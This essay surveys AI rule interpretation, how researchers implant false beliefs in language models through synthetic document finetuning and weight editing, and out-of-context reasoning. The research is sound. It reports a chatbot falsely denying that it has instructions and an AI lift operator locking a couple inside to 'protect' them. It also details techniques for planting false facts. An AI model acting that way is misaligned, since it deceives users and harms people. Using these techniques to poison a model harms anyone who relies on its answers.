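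The judges also disagreed with each other. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of the answers, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two judges agreed on roughly 70% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42.

One disagreement between the judge models o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet is close to the question of what counts as lying. A parent who wanted to keep her children away from evolution and climate change asked for a science curriculum that would still prepare them for college, and the assistant wrote a detailed one that left out both topics. o3 judged the response compliant with the spec because the curriculum contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet found that deliberately omitting well-established theories violated the requirement of factual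 accuracy. Both judges had the same text, and each reading of it is defensible. The models and the spec have changed since 2025, but a newer model would still have to decide whether an omission can be inaccurate.

He et al. approach the problem through law, quoting a maxim that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". Wittgenstein would have disputed the word "every", because applying an interpretation would then require another interpretation, and so on. But lawyers have long experience of reducing disagreement without eliminating it, by refining vague rules and agreeing on how to read them.

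To measure disagreement, He and colleagues had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations complied with a rule. If p(y) is the proportion of judges who give verdict y, the disagreement about a case is the entropy

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

which is zero when all five agree. In bits, it is about 0.72 when one judge dissents from a yes-or-no verdict and 0.97 when the judges split three to two. They tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitutions for Claude. For 20 of them, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges failed to agree in more than 85%.

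He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the judges how to interpret them, using twelve strategies based on principles that courts use. A narrow strategy keeps to the text, and a broad one reads the text in light of its purpose. For each rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy to follow. The strategies usually reduced disagreement, though only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit. This improvement wasn't guaranteed, because an instruction about how to interpret a rule is itself text that the judges have to apply.

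He and colleagues also improved consistency by having a model rewrite ambiguous rules until judges with different strategies agreed more often about them. But judges can agree on a reading that the developer never wanted. Without guidance, all five models tended towards broad readings, which can go badly wrong. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 operates a lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. During an epidemic, it locks a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

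Neither strategy settles what the chatbot should have told the user about its instructions. Reading "do not lie" narrowly requires a definition of lying, and definitions differ, while reading it broadly requires knowing the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to prevent false beliefs, the chatbot's denial does no harm, because the user already knows the truth, but the denial does violate a rule meant to let people rely on whatever the model says. The developer has to choose between these purposes, and could write the choice and this case into the specification. Baines and colleagues' results suggest adding some demonstrations of the model admitting that it has instructions, because a model that has only read the clause may recite it and then answer "No" when asked whether it has any.

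## Implanted beliefs and how far their consequences reach

A model holds a belief with a concept's full role only if it also draws the consequences of that belief. A model that recites "do not lie" and then falsely denies having instructions has learned a sentence without learning what follows from it. Something similar can happen with an ordinary fact. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that Dana lied about the shop, and the model then explains that Dana had misread the opening hours. The model has learned to produce the words "Dana lied", but it reasons as if Dana had made an honest mistake.

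Researchers usually study this with false facts. If a model starts to reason from a false fact that it previously rejected, the change almost certainly came from the experiment and not from pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model acquired in ordinary pretraining. It has three parts:

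- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when someone argues against it or tells the model to examine its own beliefs.
- Internal representation: the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, and implanted one claim at a time. They sorted 24 claims by how believable the model was likely to find them. The "cutoff" is the date when the model's pretraining text ends.

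| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The American tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

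One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is about 350°F.

### Three ways to implant a claim

The simplest method is prompting. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the one that worked best. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed.

AlphaEdit changes selected weights directly. It belongs to a family of knowledge-editing methods that first find where a network stores a fact and then rewrite it there. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain the idea with the fact that Google developed the browser Chrome. One layer of the network contains a grid of weights W, which turns a list of numbers k (the key) into another list v (the value):

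Wk = v

The key represents Chrome, and the value represents the information that Google developed it. To replace Google with Apple, the editor works out a new value v\* that would make the model answer "Apple", and then a change Δ to the weights so that

(W + Δ)k = v\*

AlphaEdit also requires ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys for a large sample of other facts, so the change Δ should not affect those facts.

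Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) leaves it to ordinary training to find the change. Slocum and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. They write a background story of several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting evidence and some of the claim's implications.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks of specific examples of each kind. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
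3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of every document. The model sees the tag in training but doesn't learn to produce it. They also mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the chat model to predict the text of this mixture, as in pretraining, but adjust only a small set of added weights.

The tag and the web pages are used because the model otherwise talks about the implanted subject too often. One model that had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could bring it up when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The tag lets the model associate this tendency with tagged text and still learn the claims.

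### Do the consequences follow?

Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways. For the cake claim, they first gave the model practical jobs, such as writing the code for a smart oven. Second, they asked about a direct consequence without mentioning the claim, such as which heat-related safety procedures a commercial bakery needs. Third, they asked for rough calculations, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the truth better, and the researchers discarded answers too vague to classify.

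Prompting and SDF both did well on all three tests, although less well with egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The SDF results are more surprising because the model was trained on documents about cakes and then had to write code for an oven. Another model, trained on inverse-cube gravity, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Some of this success may come from memory, however, because the background story already contains implications of the claim and the documents repeat them. One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, the SDF model answered yes, which is a sensible consequence of the claim. But it supported its answer with a fictional researcher, brain-scan study and analysis of 14 million trades, all taken from the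 story. It mentioned the brain scans again when asked to estimate how much tuition certain graduate programmes bring in.

The judge in the estimation test looked for such details because a model that had never learned the claim could also give a vague answer. A model that brings up the subject too readily can therefore score well without reasoning from the claim. The tag and the web pages reduced these excess mentions but did not eliminate them.

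The best evidence that SDF does more than teach sentences comes from a test in which the researchers varied the diversity of the documents but kept their number at 40,000. At the least diverse extreme, models trained only on paraphrases of the background story answered direct questions on the claim about as well as the others did, but they were much worse at applying it in the indirect tests. Repetition seems to be enough to teach a model the answer to "How hot should the oven be?", but training on documents that present the claim in many settings helps the model use that answer in a budget.

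A model trained on forty thousand paraphrases of "a lie can be true" might answer correctly whenever someone asks whether a lie can be true, but still treat Ibbieta as honest.

### Arguing with the model

Prompting and SDF have similar effects until someone challenges the model. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The original model, with the Kansas claim in its prompt, then correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

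The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave in. SDF models mostly held on, sometimes telling their opponent it was wrong and quoting evidence from the background story. When the researchers pointed out a conflict with other things the model knew, it often said the matter needed a nuanced understanding and kept both beliefs. This shows that the beliefs were robust, but not that the models reasoned well about them. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F should see at least some conflict with the many recipes that call for 350°F.

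The researchers also tested whether more time to think would help a model notice such conflicts. They used SDF to implant six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers. They made it reason for longer by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, telling it to imagine working for up to a full day, and forcing it to use a set number of tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims. In one case, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice but still decided on 450°F. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one during their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

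Slocum and colleagues stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. Newer models can reason usefully for much longer, so this result may not hold for them. But the researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own beliefs, in which case longer reasoning wouldn't help.

Evidence weakened the implanted beliefs much more than argument did. When the researchers made it look as if the model had searched the web and found a full account of the truth, its belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But the original model was about as easily swayed by search results that supported the false claim. The SDF models' implanted beliefs may therefore have been much like ordinary ones in giving way to any page that looks authoritative.

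*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the convenience of a prompt with the strength of SDF. The model trains on documents that each come with a list of facts in the prompt, so that it learns to believe whatever facts are listed. This works better than prompting an untrained model, but the model still abandons these beliefs when a user pushes back over several turns, unlike beliefs from ordinary SDF.

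### Computing with a law and calling it false

SDF worked least well with egregious claims. For example, the model trained on inverse-cube gravity uses that law to solve physics problems, but when researchers show it a text that states the law and ask what is false in the text, it correctly identifies the law as false.

Solving a problem and criticising a text may draw on different things the model has learned. This may explain its behaviour better than saying that it only half believes the claim, which doesn't explain why it behaves differently in these two tasks. The SDF documents include many passages that use the inverse-cube law and few, if any, in which someone looks for mistakes in it, while pretraining included a great deal of text about errors in physics. The model would then resemble the ones that learned one rule for tagged text and another for untagged text, except that here the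 type of task decides which rule applies.

The wording of the test could also explain part of the result. The researchers tell the model that the text contains false beliefs, so it has to reject something. Its answer shows that it is less confident in the inverse-cube law than in the rest of the text, but may not show that it would reject the law without that instruction. The Kansas model was given the same instruction but kept its implanted claim and objected instead to the details of a six-week abortion ban.

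Another test makes wording a less likely explanation for the result. When SDF models were shown the full true and false stories side by side and asked which was more likely, they often chose the true one for egregious claims.

The gravity model may have used the law without believing it, just as engineers calculate with Newton's law of gravity although they know that Einstein's theory replaced it. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF models with a model that had been told to pretend a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In invented situations where a false answer would hurt someone, it gave up subtle claims and claims about earlier events much more often than SDF models did. This is good evidence that SDF produces more than pretence for those two classes of claim. The researchers don't report a similar difference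 for egregious claims, so the gravity model may still be using the law without believing it.

This case is awkward for a theory of inferential role because the model uses the inverse-cube law to solve problems but rejects the law when asked to criticise a text that states it. Harman lets other factors override a disposition to infer, so we could say that the model accepts the law but a request for criticism overrides the acceptance, or equally that it rejects the law but a physics problem overrides the rejection. A tester who used only one kind of task would confidently reach one of these conclusions without seeing the evidence for the other.

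### What probes can show

Researchers can also look inside the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a statement, the probe calculates

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers choose the weights w and the number b so that the probe gives high values for statements they know to be true and low values for ones they know to be false. They then apply it to new statements.

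Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 statements that put things into broad categories, such as the true statement that a Colombian airline is a company or the false one that it is an artist. For the cake claim, they would then check whether the probe classed "450°F" as a true answer and "350°F" as a false one. Both prompting and SDF reversed these classifications for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

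The result for prompting suggests that the probe can't establish whether the models believed the claims. In prompted models, the probe also rated the false claims as true, but those models abandoned the claims under mild pressure. This kind of probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which doesn't require belief. The probe also worked less well on statements written as ordinary chat, where it gave the false claims high scores even in the original model.

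The researchers therefore tried a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 true facts that they hadn't implanted. They then trained a new probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because the probe had seen implanted truths as well as implanted falsehoods, it couldn't succeed merely by recognising synthetic documents.

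This probe correctly identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on all events after the cutoff and on three of the five before it, so the model's activity for those claims gave no simple sign that they were false.

Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The researchers found that the probe responded to activity associated with falsehoods and hypothetical situations, as one would expect from disbelief, but also to activity associated with whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting the tone in which the claim was presented during training. A model could associate a claim with surprise and still believe it, as people do with facts they find astonishing.

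### Ripple effects

AlphaEdit failed these tests partly because of the format it requires. It makes changes of the form "Chrome's developer: Google → Apple", so Slocum and colleagues had to break each background story into many such pieces. A short piece like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" leaves out which amendment passed. In a longer piece, the key (the numbers the method reads off for the subject) is less specific to the subject, because it also carries information about the words before it. A single simple fact is a fairer test of methods like AlphaEdit.

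Even one simple fact has consequences, which researchers call ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests for them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists its six criteria. Suppose an editor changes Maya's father from Tom to Leo, who is a baker. An ideal edit would then meet these criteria:

- Logical generalization: Leo's children now include Maya.
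- Compositionality I, which combines the edit with facts about Leo: Maya's father is a baker.
- Compositionality II, which reaches Maya through another fact: if she founded Finch Books, the father of its founder is Leo.
- Subject aliasing: the change also applies when someone refers to Maya by her pen name.
- Preservation, which concerns relations with several correct answers: if an edit gives Maya a new brother, she keeps the brothers she already had.
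- Relation specificity: Maya's height stays the same.

The step from "Leo is Maya's father" to "Maya is Leo's child" is a very strong candidate for a constitutive inference, so it is striking that *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category. *RIPPLECOT* instead reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and that performance generally falls as the number of steps grows. A model that fails any of these tests may still have the concept of a father, because the edit may not have changed whatever the model uses to answer questions about Leo.

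Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods of 2023 often failed to update related facts, and that simply putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. They measured how many related facts changed as they should, and how many facts that should have stayed the same were wrong after the edit.

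| Method | Related facts correctly changed | Other facts damaged |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |

AlphaEdit carried changes through to their consequences better than the three methods above it in the table, but did more damage than any of the others, even though its designers meant it to preserve existing knowledge. The equations suggest a reason. The key represents Maya, not specifically Maya's father. If a question about her height produces nearly the same key k, the edit can't change the value for her father without also changing the value for her height. A question about Leo's children produces a different key, which the edit may barely affect. So the method can easily change too much about Maya and too little about Leo. In Huang and colleagues' data, edits did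 more damage when the keys of the facts to be preserved were closer to the edited key. This fits the explanation for why the method changes too much, but they caution that it is only a correlation.

Successors to AlphaEdit try to make the change more precise. Park and colleagues remove from the key any information common to many subjects, such as being a proper noun, and report that this preserves other knowledge much better than AlphaEdit does. But they tested their method on benchmarks that cover only the edited fact, paraphrases of it and some neighbouring facts. These benchmarks use "generalization" to mean success with paraphrases, so a model could get a perfect generalization score and still leave Maya out when asked to list Leo's children.

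Huang and colleagues propose a method that plans an edit by listing related facts that should change and others that should stay. It then searches for a change to the weights that suits both lists, and cancels the edit if the plan looks too risky. They report improvements of at least 7.0% on RippleEdits in both carrying changes through and preserving other facts. However, a separate procedure uses logical rules to list the consequences before the edit. If the edited model says that Leo's children include Maya, the edit may have added that fact directly. Slocum and colleagues' background stories raise the same doubt. In both cases, something other than the model worked out some of the consequences in advance, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model inferred it.

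### How far a change spreads

If training changes one belief, one might expect related beliefs to change as well, and the more distant ones to change less. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a small test of this with probes. The experimenter trained two Llama 3 models on three false claims: the one about cakes, one about a new dwarf planet, and one that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. For each claim, the experimenter wrote 20 statements that the claim should make more likely without guaranteeing them. The table gives the probe's average scores before and after training, where 1 means true:

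| Claim and model | The claim itself | Its consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3 billion weights | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| Cakes, 8 billion weights | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Planet, 3 billion weights | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| Planet, 8 billion weights | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Mathematics, 3 billion weights | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion weights | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

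Training raised belief in every implanted claim. In the smaller model, belief in the claims' consequences rose too, but some unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same also shifted. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but belief in the consequences clearly rose only for the mathematical claim. The larger model's changes seem to have stayed closer to the text it was trained on, and it wasn't simply better at working out what follows from a claim.

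These numbers are unreliable measures of how strongly a model believes something. Before any false training, the smaller model's probe gave a score of 0.68 to the claim that mathematics varies from place to place, which no competent chatbot would assert. Some of the consequences also follow only weakly from the implanted belief. For example, the discovery of another dwarf planet makes it only slightly more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. A small shift is therefore not necessarily a failure, though a shift in the wrong direction probably is.

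*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares SDF with training on conversations. Fine-tuning models on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect as questions moved further from politics, but it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of illness changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

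This seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues, whose models used implanted claims in practical tasks. The difference may come from the content of the documents. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F can put that number in a smart oven's code, but if it learns that factory farming is worse than it thought, how it should change a recipe for chicken soup is much less clear. Whether it should change the recipe also depends on its values, and the documents presented information about farming, not a policy for recipes.

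So distance in topic is a poor guide to which beliefs should change. An oven's repair bill is far in topic from a cake recipe, but it follows from the temperature. Maya's height is only one step from her father, but it should stay the same.

### When the right consequences are undefined

All of these tests assume that someone knows what follows from an implanted claim, but often nobody does. Suppose a model is trained to believe that Maya's father is now Leo, who is married to Ines. This suggests that Ines is now Maya's mother, because most married men have children with their wives. But Leo might have had Maya with her original mother. The implanted claim doesn't settle which is true, so a test shouldn't count either answer as the only right one.

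The gravity claim raises a harder version of the problem. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the length of the year would change if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, or whether something would keep it the same. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r and speed v, gravity has to supply an acceleration of v²/r. If gravity supplies K/r³, where K is a constant for the Sun, then:

1. v²/r = K/r³, so v = √K/r.
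2. The planet's year is T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√K.
3. We can choose K so that T is 365 days at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

So the Earth's year can stay as it is, but with K fixed in this way, a planet's year is proportional to r² instead of the real law's r^1.5. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9. Its orbit would also be unstable, so a small nudge would send it spiralling inwards or outwards. Anyone who accepts the inverse-cube law must therefore give up something else, such as the measured distance to Mars, the rest of Newton's mechanics or centuries of observations. Quine pointed out that the failed prediction doesn't determine which of these to give up.

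The consequences also depend on whether we are learning about gravity or imagining a change in it. Someone who learns that gravity has always followed an inverse-cube law will still believe that the year has 365 days, because people have counted them. But someone who imagines that gravity changes to an inverse-cube law tomorrow should expect the length of the year to change. An edit that only replaces "inverse square" with "inverse cube" doesn't distinguish these cases, and one could even ask whether the new law is still about gravity.

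In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues describe 12 open problems of this general kind. Some concern how to define a successful edit, some concern how to build tests for it, and some concern whether language models have beliefs that anyone can edit. They propose to judge edits against a rational Bayesian agent. Such an agent has a degree of confidence in every claim, and when it learns A, its confidence in any other claim B becomes

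P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

This lets us answer the question about Maya's mother. Suppose the agent's confidence that Leo is Maya's father was 0.001, and its confidence that Leo is her father and Ines is her mother was 0.0009. After learning that Leo is her father, it should be 90% confident that Ines is her mother. The right consequence is a degree of confidence that depends on what the agent believed before.

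The standard is less useful for egregious claims. A well-informed agent's confidence in inverse-cube gravity is close to zero, so the formula divides one tiny number by another. Whether the agent should then doubt the distance to Mars or the rest of mechanics depends on tiny differences in probability between possibilities it had never taken seriously. If its confidence in the claim was exactly zero, the formula gives no answer.

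The standard may also be wrong for language models. Hase and colleagues ask when these models are like rational agents rather than databases or simulators of many different agents. In a database, someone can change the entry for Maya's father without changing the entry for Leo's children. A simulator could still produce some people who think Tom is her father and others who think Leo is. Slocum and colleagues' results don't settle which description fits. The Kansas model defended its belief like a stubborn person, while the gravity model's answers depended on the type of task, as a simulator's might.

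A detailed background story answers part of the objection because it can specify which consequences hold in the imagined world, which is partly why Slocum and colleagues use one. In their gravity story, Newton himself discovered the inverse-cube law and published it in 1687. This implies that the law has always been true, so the year should still have 365 days. Similarly, a story about Maya could specify that Leo and Ines had her together. Consistency with the story and clear statements of its content mattered much more than how realistic the documents looked. For all but the egregious claims, even a notice that the document was false made little difference.

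But the story can only settle what it mentions. It may explain why the year is the same length but leave out Mars. If the writers add Mars, the model could still go wrong on the moons of Jupiter, and each addition leaves less for the model to infer on its own. A longer story also can't make the inverse-cube law fit the physics the model already knows. This may be one reason egregious claims were the most fragile. Slocum and colleagues could predict much of the variation in SDF's success across claims from how probable the original model found each claim, with r² near 0.6 on most of their measures.

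Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and say that implanting connected systems of beliefs or beliefs about values may be different. For the concept of lying, it could be easier or harder, depending on the belief. The claim that a lie can be true conflicts with little else that a model has read, since most philosophers and ordinary speakers already accept it. Grotius's exception for robbers is harder because it leaves many consequences open. If misleading a robber isn't a lie, a developer still has to decide whether it is a lie to mislead the robber's lawyer, or a man wrongly taken for a robber.

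## Reasoning from a text in view and learning from the same text

A developer who has decided what Grotius's exception implies for the robber's lawyer still has to get the model to act on it. She can put the document in the model's prompt, or she can train the model on it and leave it out of the prompt. If the model infers from the document in its prompt that misleading a robber isn't a lie, it has made an in-context inference. If it reaches the same conclusion without the document in its prompt, using information it met only in training, it has made an out-of-context inference. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) credits Lukas Berglund and colleagues with introducing the term "out-of-context reasoning" in 2023.

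A model can often draw a conclusion from a text in its prompt and fail to draw it after training on the same text. Part of the reason is what training rewards. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, next-token training adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is a penalty for one token in the text. The penalty is close to zero if the model gave that token a probability near 1, and it grows as the probability falls. If the text implies something without stating it, the implication has no term of its own, so the model is not guaranteed to learn it.

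### Facts learned in one direction

In a common test, a model learns about invented celebrities from sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on such sentences often couldn't say who directed the film, and called this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on such a sentence directly reinforces predicting the film from the name, but not the name from the film.

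The models can reverse the sentence when it is in view. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, the same celebrity facts in two ways. The model matched descriptions to names almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on the dataset. The dataset also included other celebrities whose names did come after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names, whatever the description.

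The curse still affected ordinary training in 2026. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared it with training in which the model has to restore hidden words from the text on both sides of them. They also tried a version for models that read from left to right, which puts a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the complete sentence. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that models answered correctly:

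| Facts | Ordinary training | Hidden words, both sides | Hidden words, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | near 0 | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Invented celebrities | near 0 | 86.4 | 45.0 |

The failure of ordinary training is especially clear with the artificial facts. There were 40,000 sentences, and the experimenters held back the reversed form of only 200 facts, so the model saw thousands of facts in both directions and still didn't reverse the remaining 200.

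Hiding words helps because it trains the model to predict the name from the film. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. They also found that the network's internal activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reversed fact, and a simple classifier had trouble telling such pairs from some pairs of different facts. The models seemed to have stored a fact and its reversal separately, although this kind of classifier could miss a more complicated connection between them.

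A person who has the concept of a father and learns that Leo is Maya's father also learns that Maya is Leo's child. A model trained with hidden words may answer questions about both correctly because it has learned two separate facts, without inferring one from the other. If so, a later correction to one could leave the other unchanged.

### Writing the consequences into the data

Since models draw inferences well from text in view, a developer can have a model write down what follows from the training documents, then add those inferences to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and also read the whole dataset and write out inferences that connected one document with the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt.

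They also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. A model might learn that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to conclude that gruds are rony. Prompting beat plain fine-tuning here too, though by a smaller margin, and fine-tuning on the enlarged data often beat prompting.

Plain fine-tuning also did better than chance on the reversals in this set. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts helped the model reach the answer without reversing anything. If a model learns that birds include eagles and separately that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds. A concept like "lie" might benefit in the same way, because it is connected with so many others. However, when the training documents gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything that followed from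 it, the model did poorly even with the documents in its prompt.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap with 75 invented news items. In one, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A model that understands this should say that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights usually answered such questions correctly with the news in the prompt, but did poorly after plain fine-tuning on the news. The method that worked best was to have the model write questions about each item, answer them with the item in the prompt, and then train on the questions and answers alone. For the larger models, this nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding.

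The arrangement of the training text mattered a great deal. When the researchers left the news item at the start of each training conversation, the models learned almost nothing from the questions and answers that followed. The formula for L suggests why. A model that can see and use the definition of addiplication already gives "28" a high probability, so the penalty for that token is small and the weights hardly change.

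Many specifications define a concept and then apply it to cases. A document might define lying on its first page and apply the definition to Ibbieta on its second. A model that interprets the definition correctly can use it to predict the verdict on Ibbieta, so it may learn little from the verdict. Park, Zhang and Tanaka warn that textbooks and scientific papers could have the same problem. Training the model on some of the worked cases without the preceding definition would avoid this.

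### Joining two learned facts

Some conclusions depend on two facts that the model learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model must go from Russ to Hay, then from Hay to Showing. The training data also included 450 other sets of facts with their two-hop questions and answers, as examples of the task.

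All four models could recall the separate facts. They usually answered correctly when allowed to write out the step through Hay, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Written reasoning helps because it turns part of an out-of-context inference into an in-context one. Once the model has written "Hay", it can recall Hay's birthplace as if the user had asked about Hay.

Llama 3 8B did better than chance without written reasoning when both facts were in the prompt, or when they had always appeared in the same training documents. But training on shared documents may only have taught it to associate Russ with Showing. The clearest success came when the model already knew the second fact from pretraining. After learning that an invented woman's favourite programming language is Scala, the model could sometimes give the year her favourite language was released. It answered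 about 20% of such questions correctly, which it couldn't have done from memory because the woman doesn't exist.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on a fact teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an answer, but may not store it in a form the network can use to look up something else. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a similar explanation. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch. It learned every separate fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. It could answer a new two-hop question if the second fact had appeared in those training questions, even if the first hadn't, but it always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

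The network's eight layers work in order, and it had usually identified the person in the middle, such as Hay, by the fifth. The later layers then had to find Hay's birthplace to answer the question. But when the network learned "Hay was born in Showing" as a separate fact, the early layers found "Showing" and the later ones only passed it on, so the later layers never learned to look up that fact themselves.

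This diagnosis suggests running the same layers twice, so that the second pass can use whatever the early layers have learned. The change made the small network much better at the questions it had failed, but it may not be enough for a language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used sequences of a few symbols. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) instead trained networks to predict every token, as developers train language models. An ordinary transformer and one with repeated layers both answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose middle entity hadn't appeared in any two-hop training example. A new design did better at first, but its accuracy later declined even though it could still recall both facts.

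Having the facts in view doesn't guarantee success either. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a short passage gives three people's birth years and states that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of one of those others. No model with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of pretraining reliably did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Released models can do far more. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, without written reasoning, scored above 50% on questions that needed five or six steps. So chaining facts without written reasoning improves as models do, but that score doesn't show whether a frontier model could chain two facts it had just learned from fine-tuning.

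### Rules that no document states

Training can also teach a model something that isn't stated in any document. Treutlein and colleagues reported several examples in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". The fact that City 50337 was Paris wasn't in any of the documents, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it. When asked which city it was, what country it was in or what people ate there, the model answered correctly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

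In another task, the model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, for example that 19 gives 6. It could often write down the rule (divide by 3 and round down) and sometimes run the function backwards. Here training worked better than prompting. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it had after fine-tuning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

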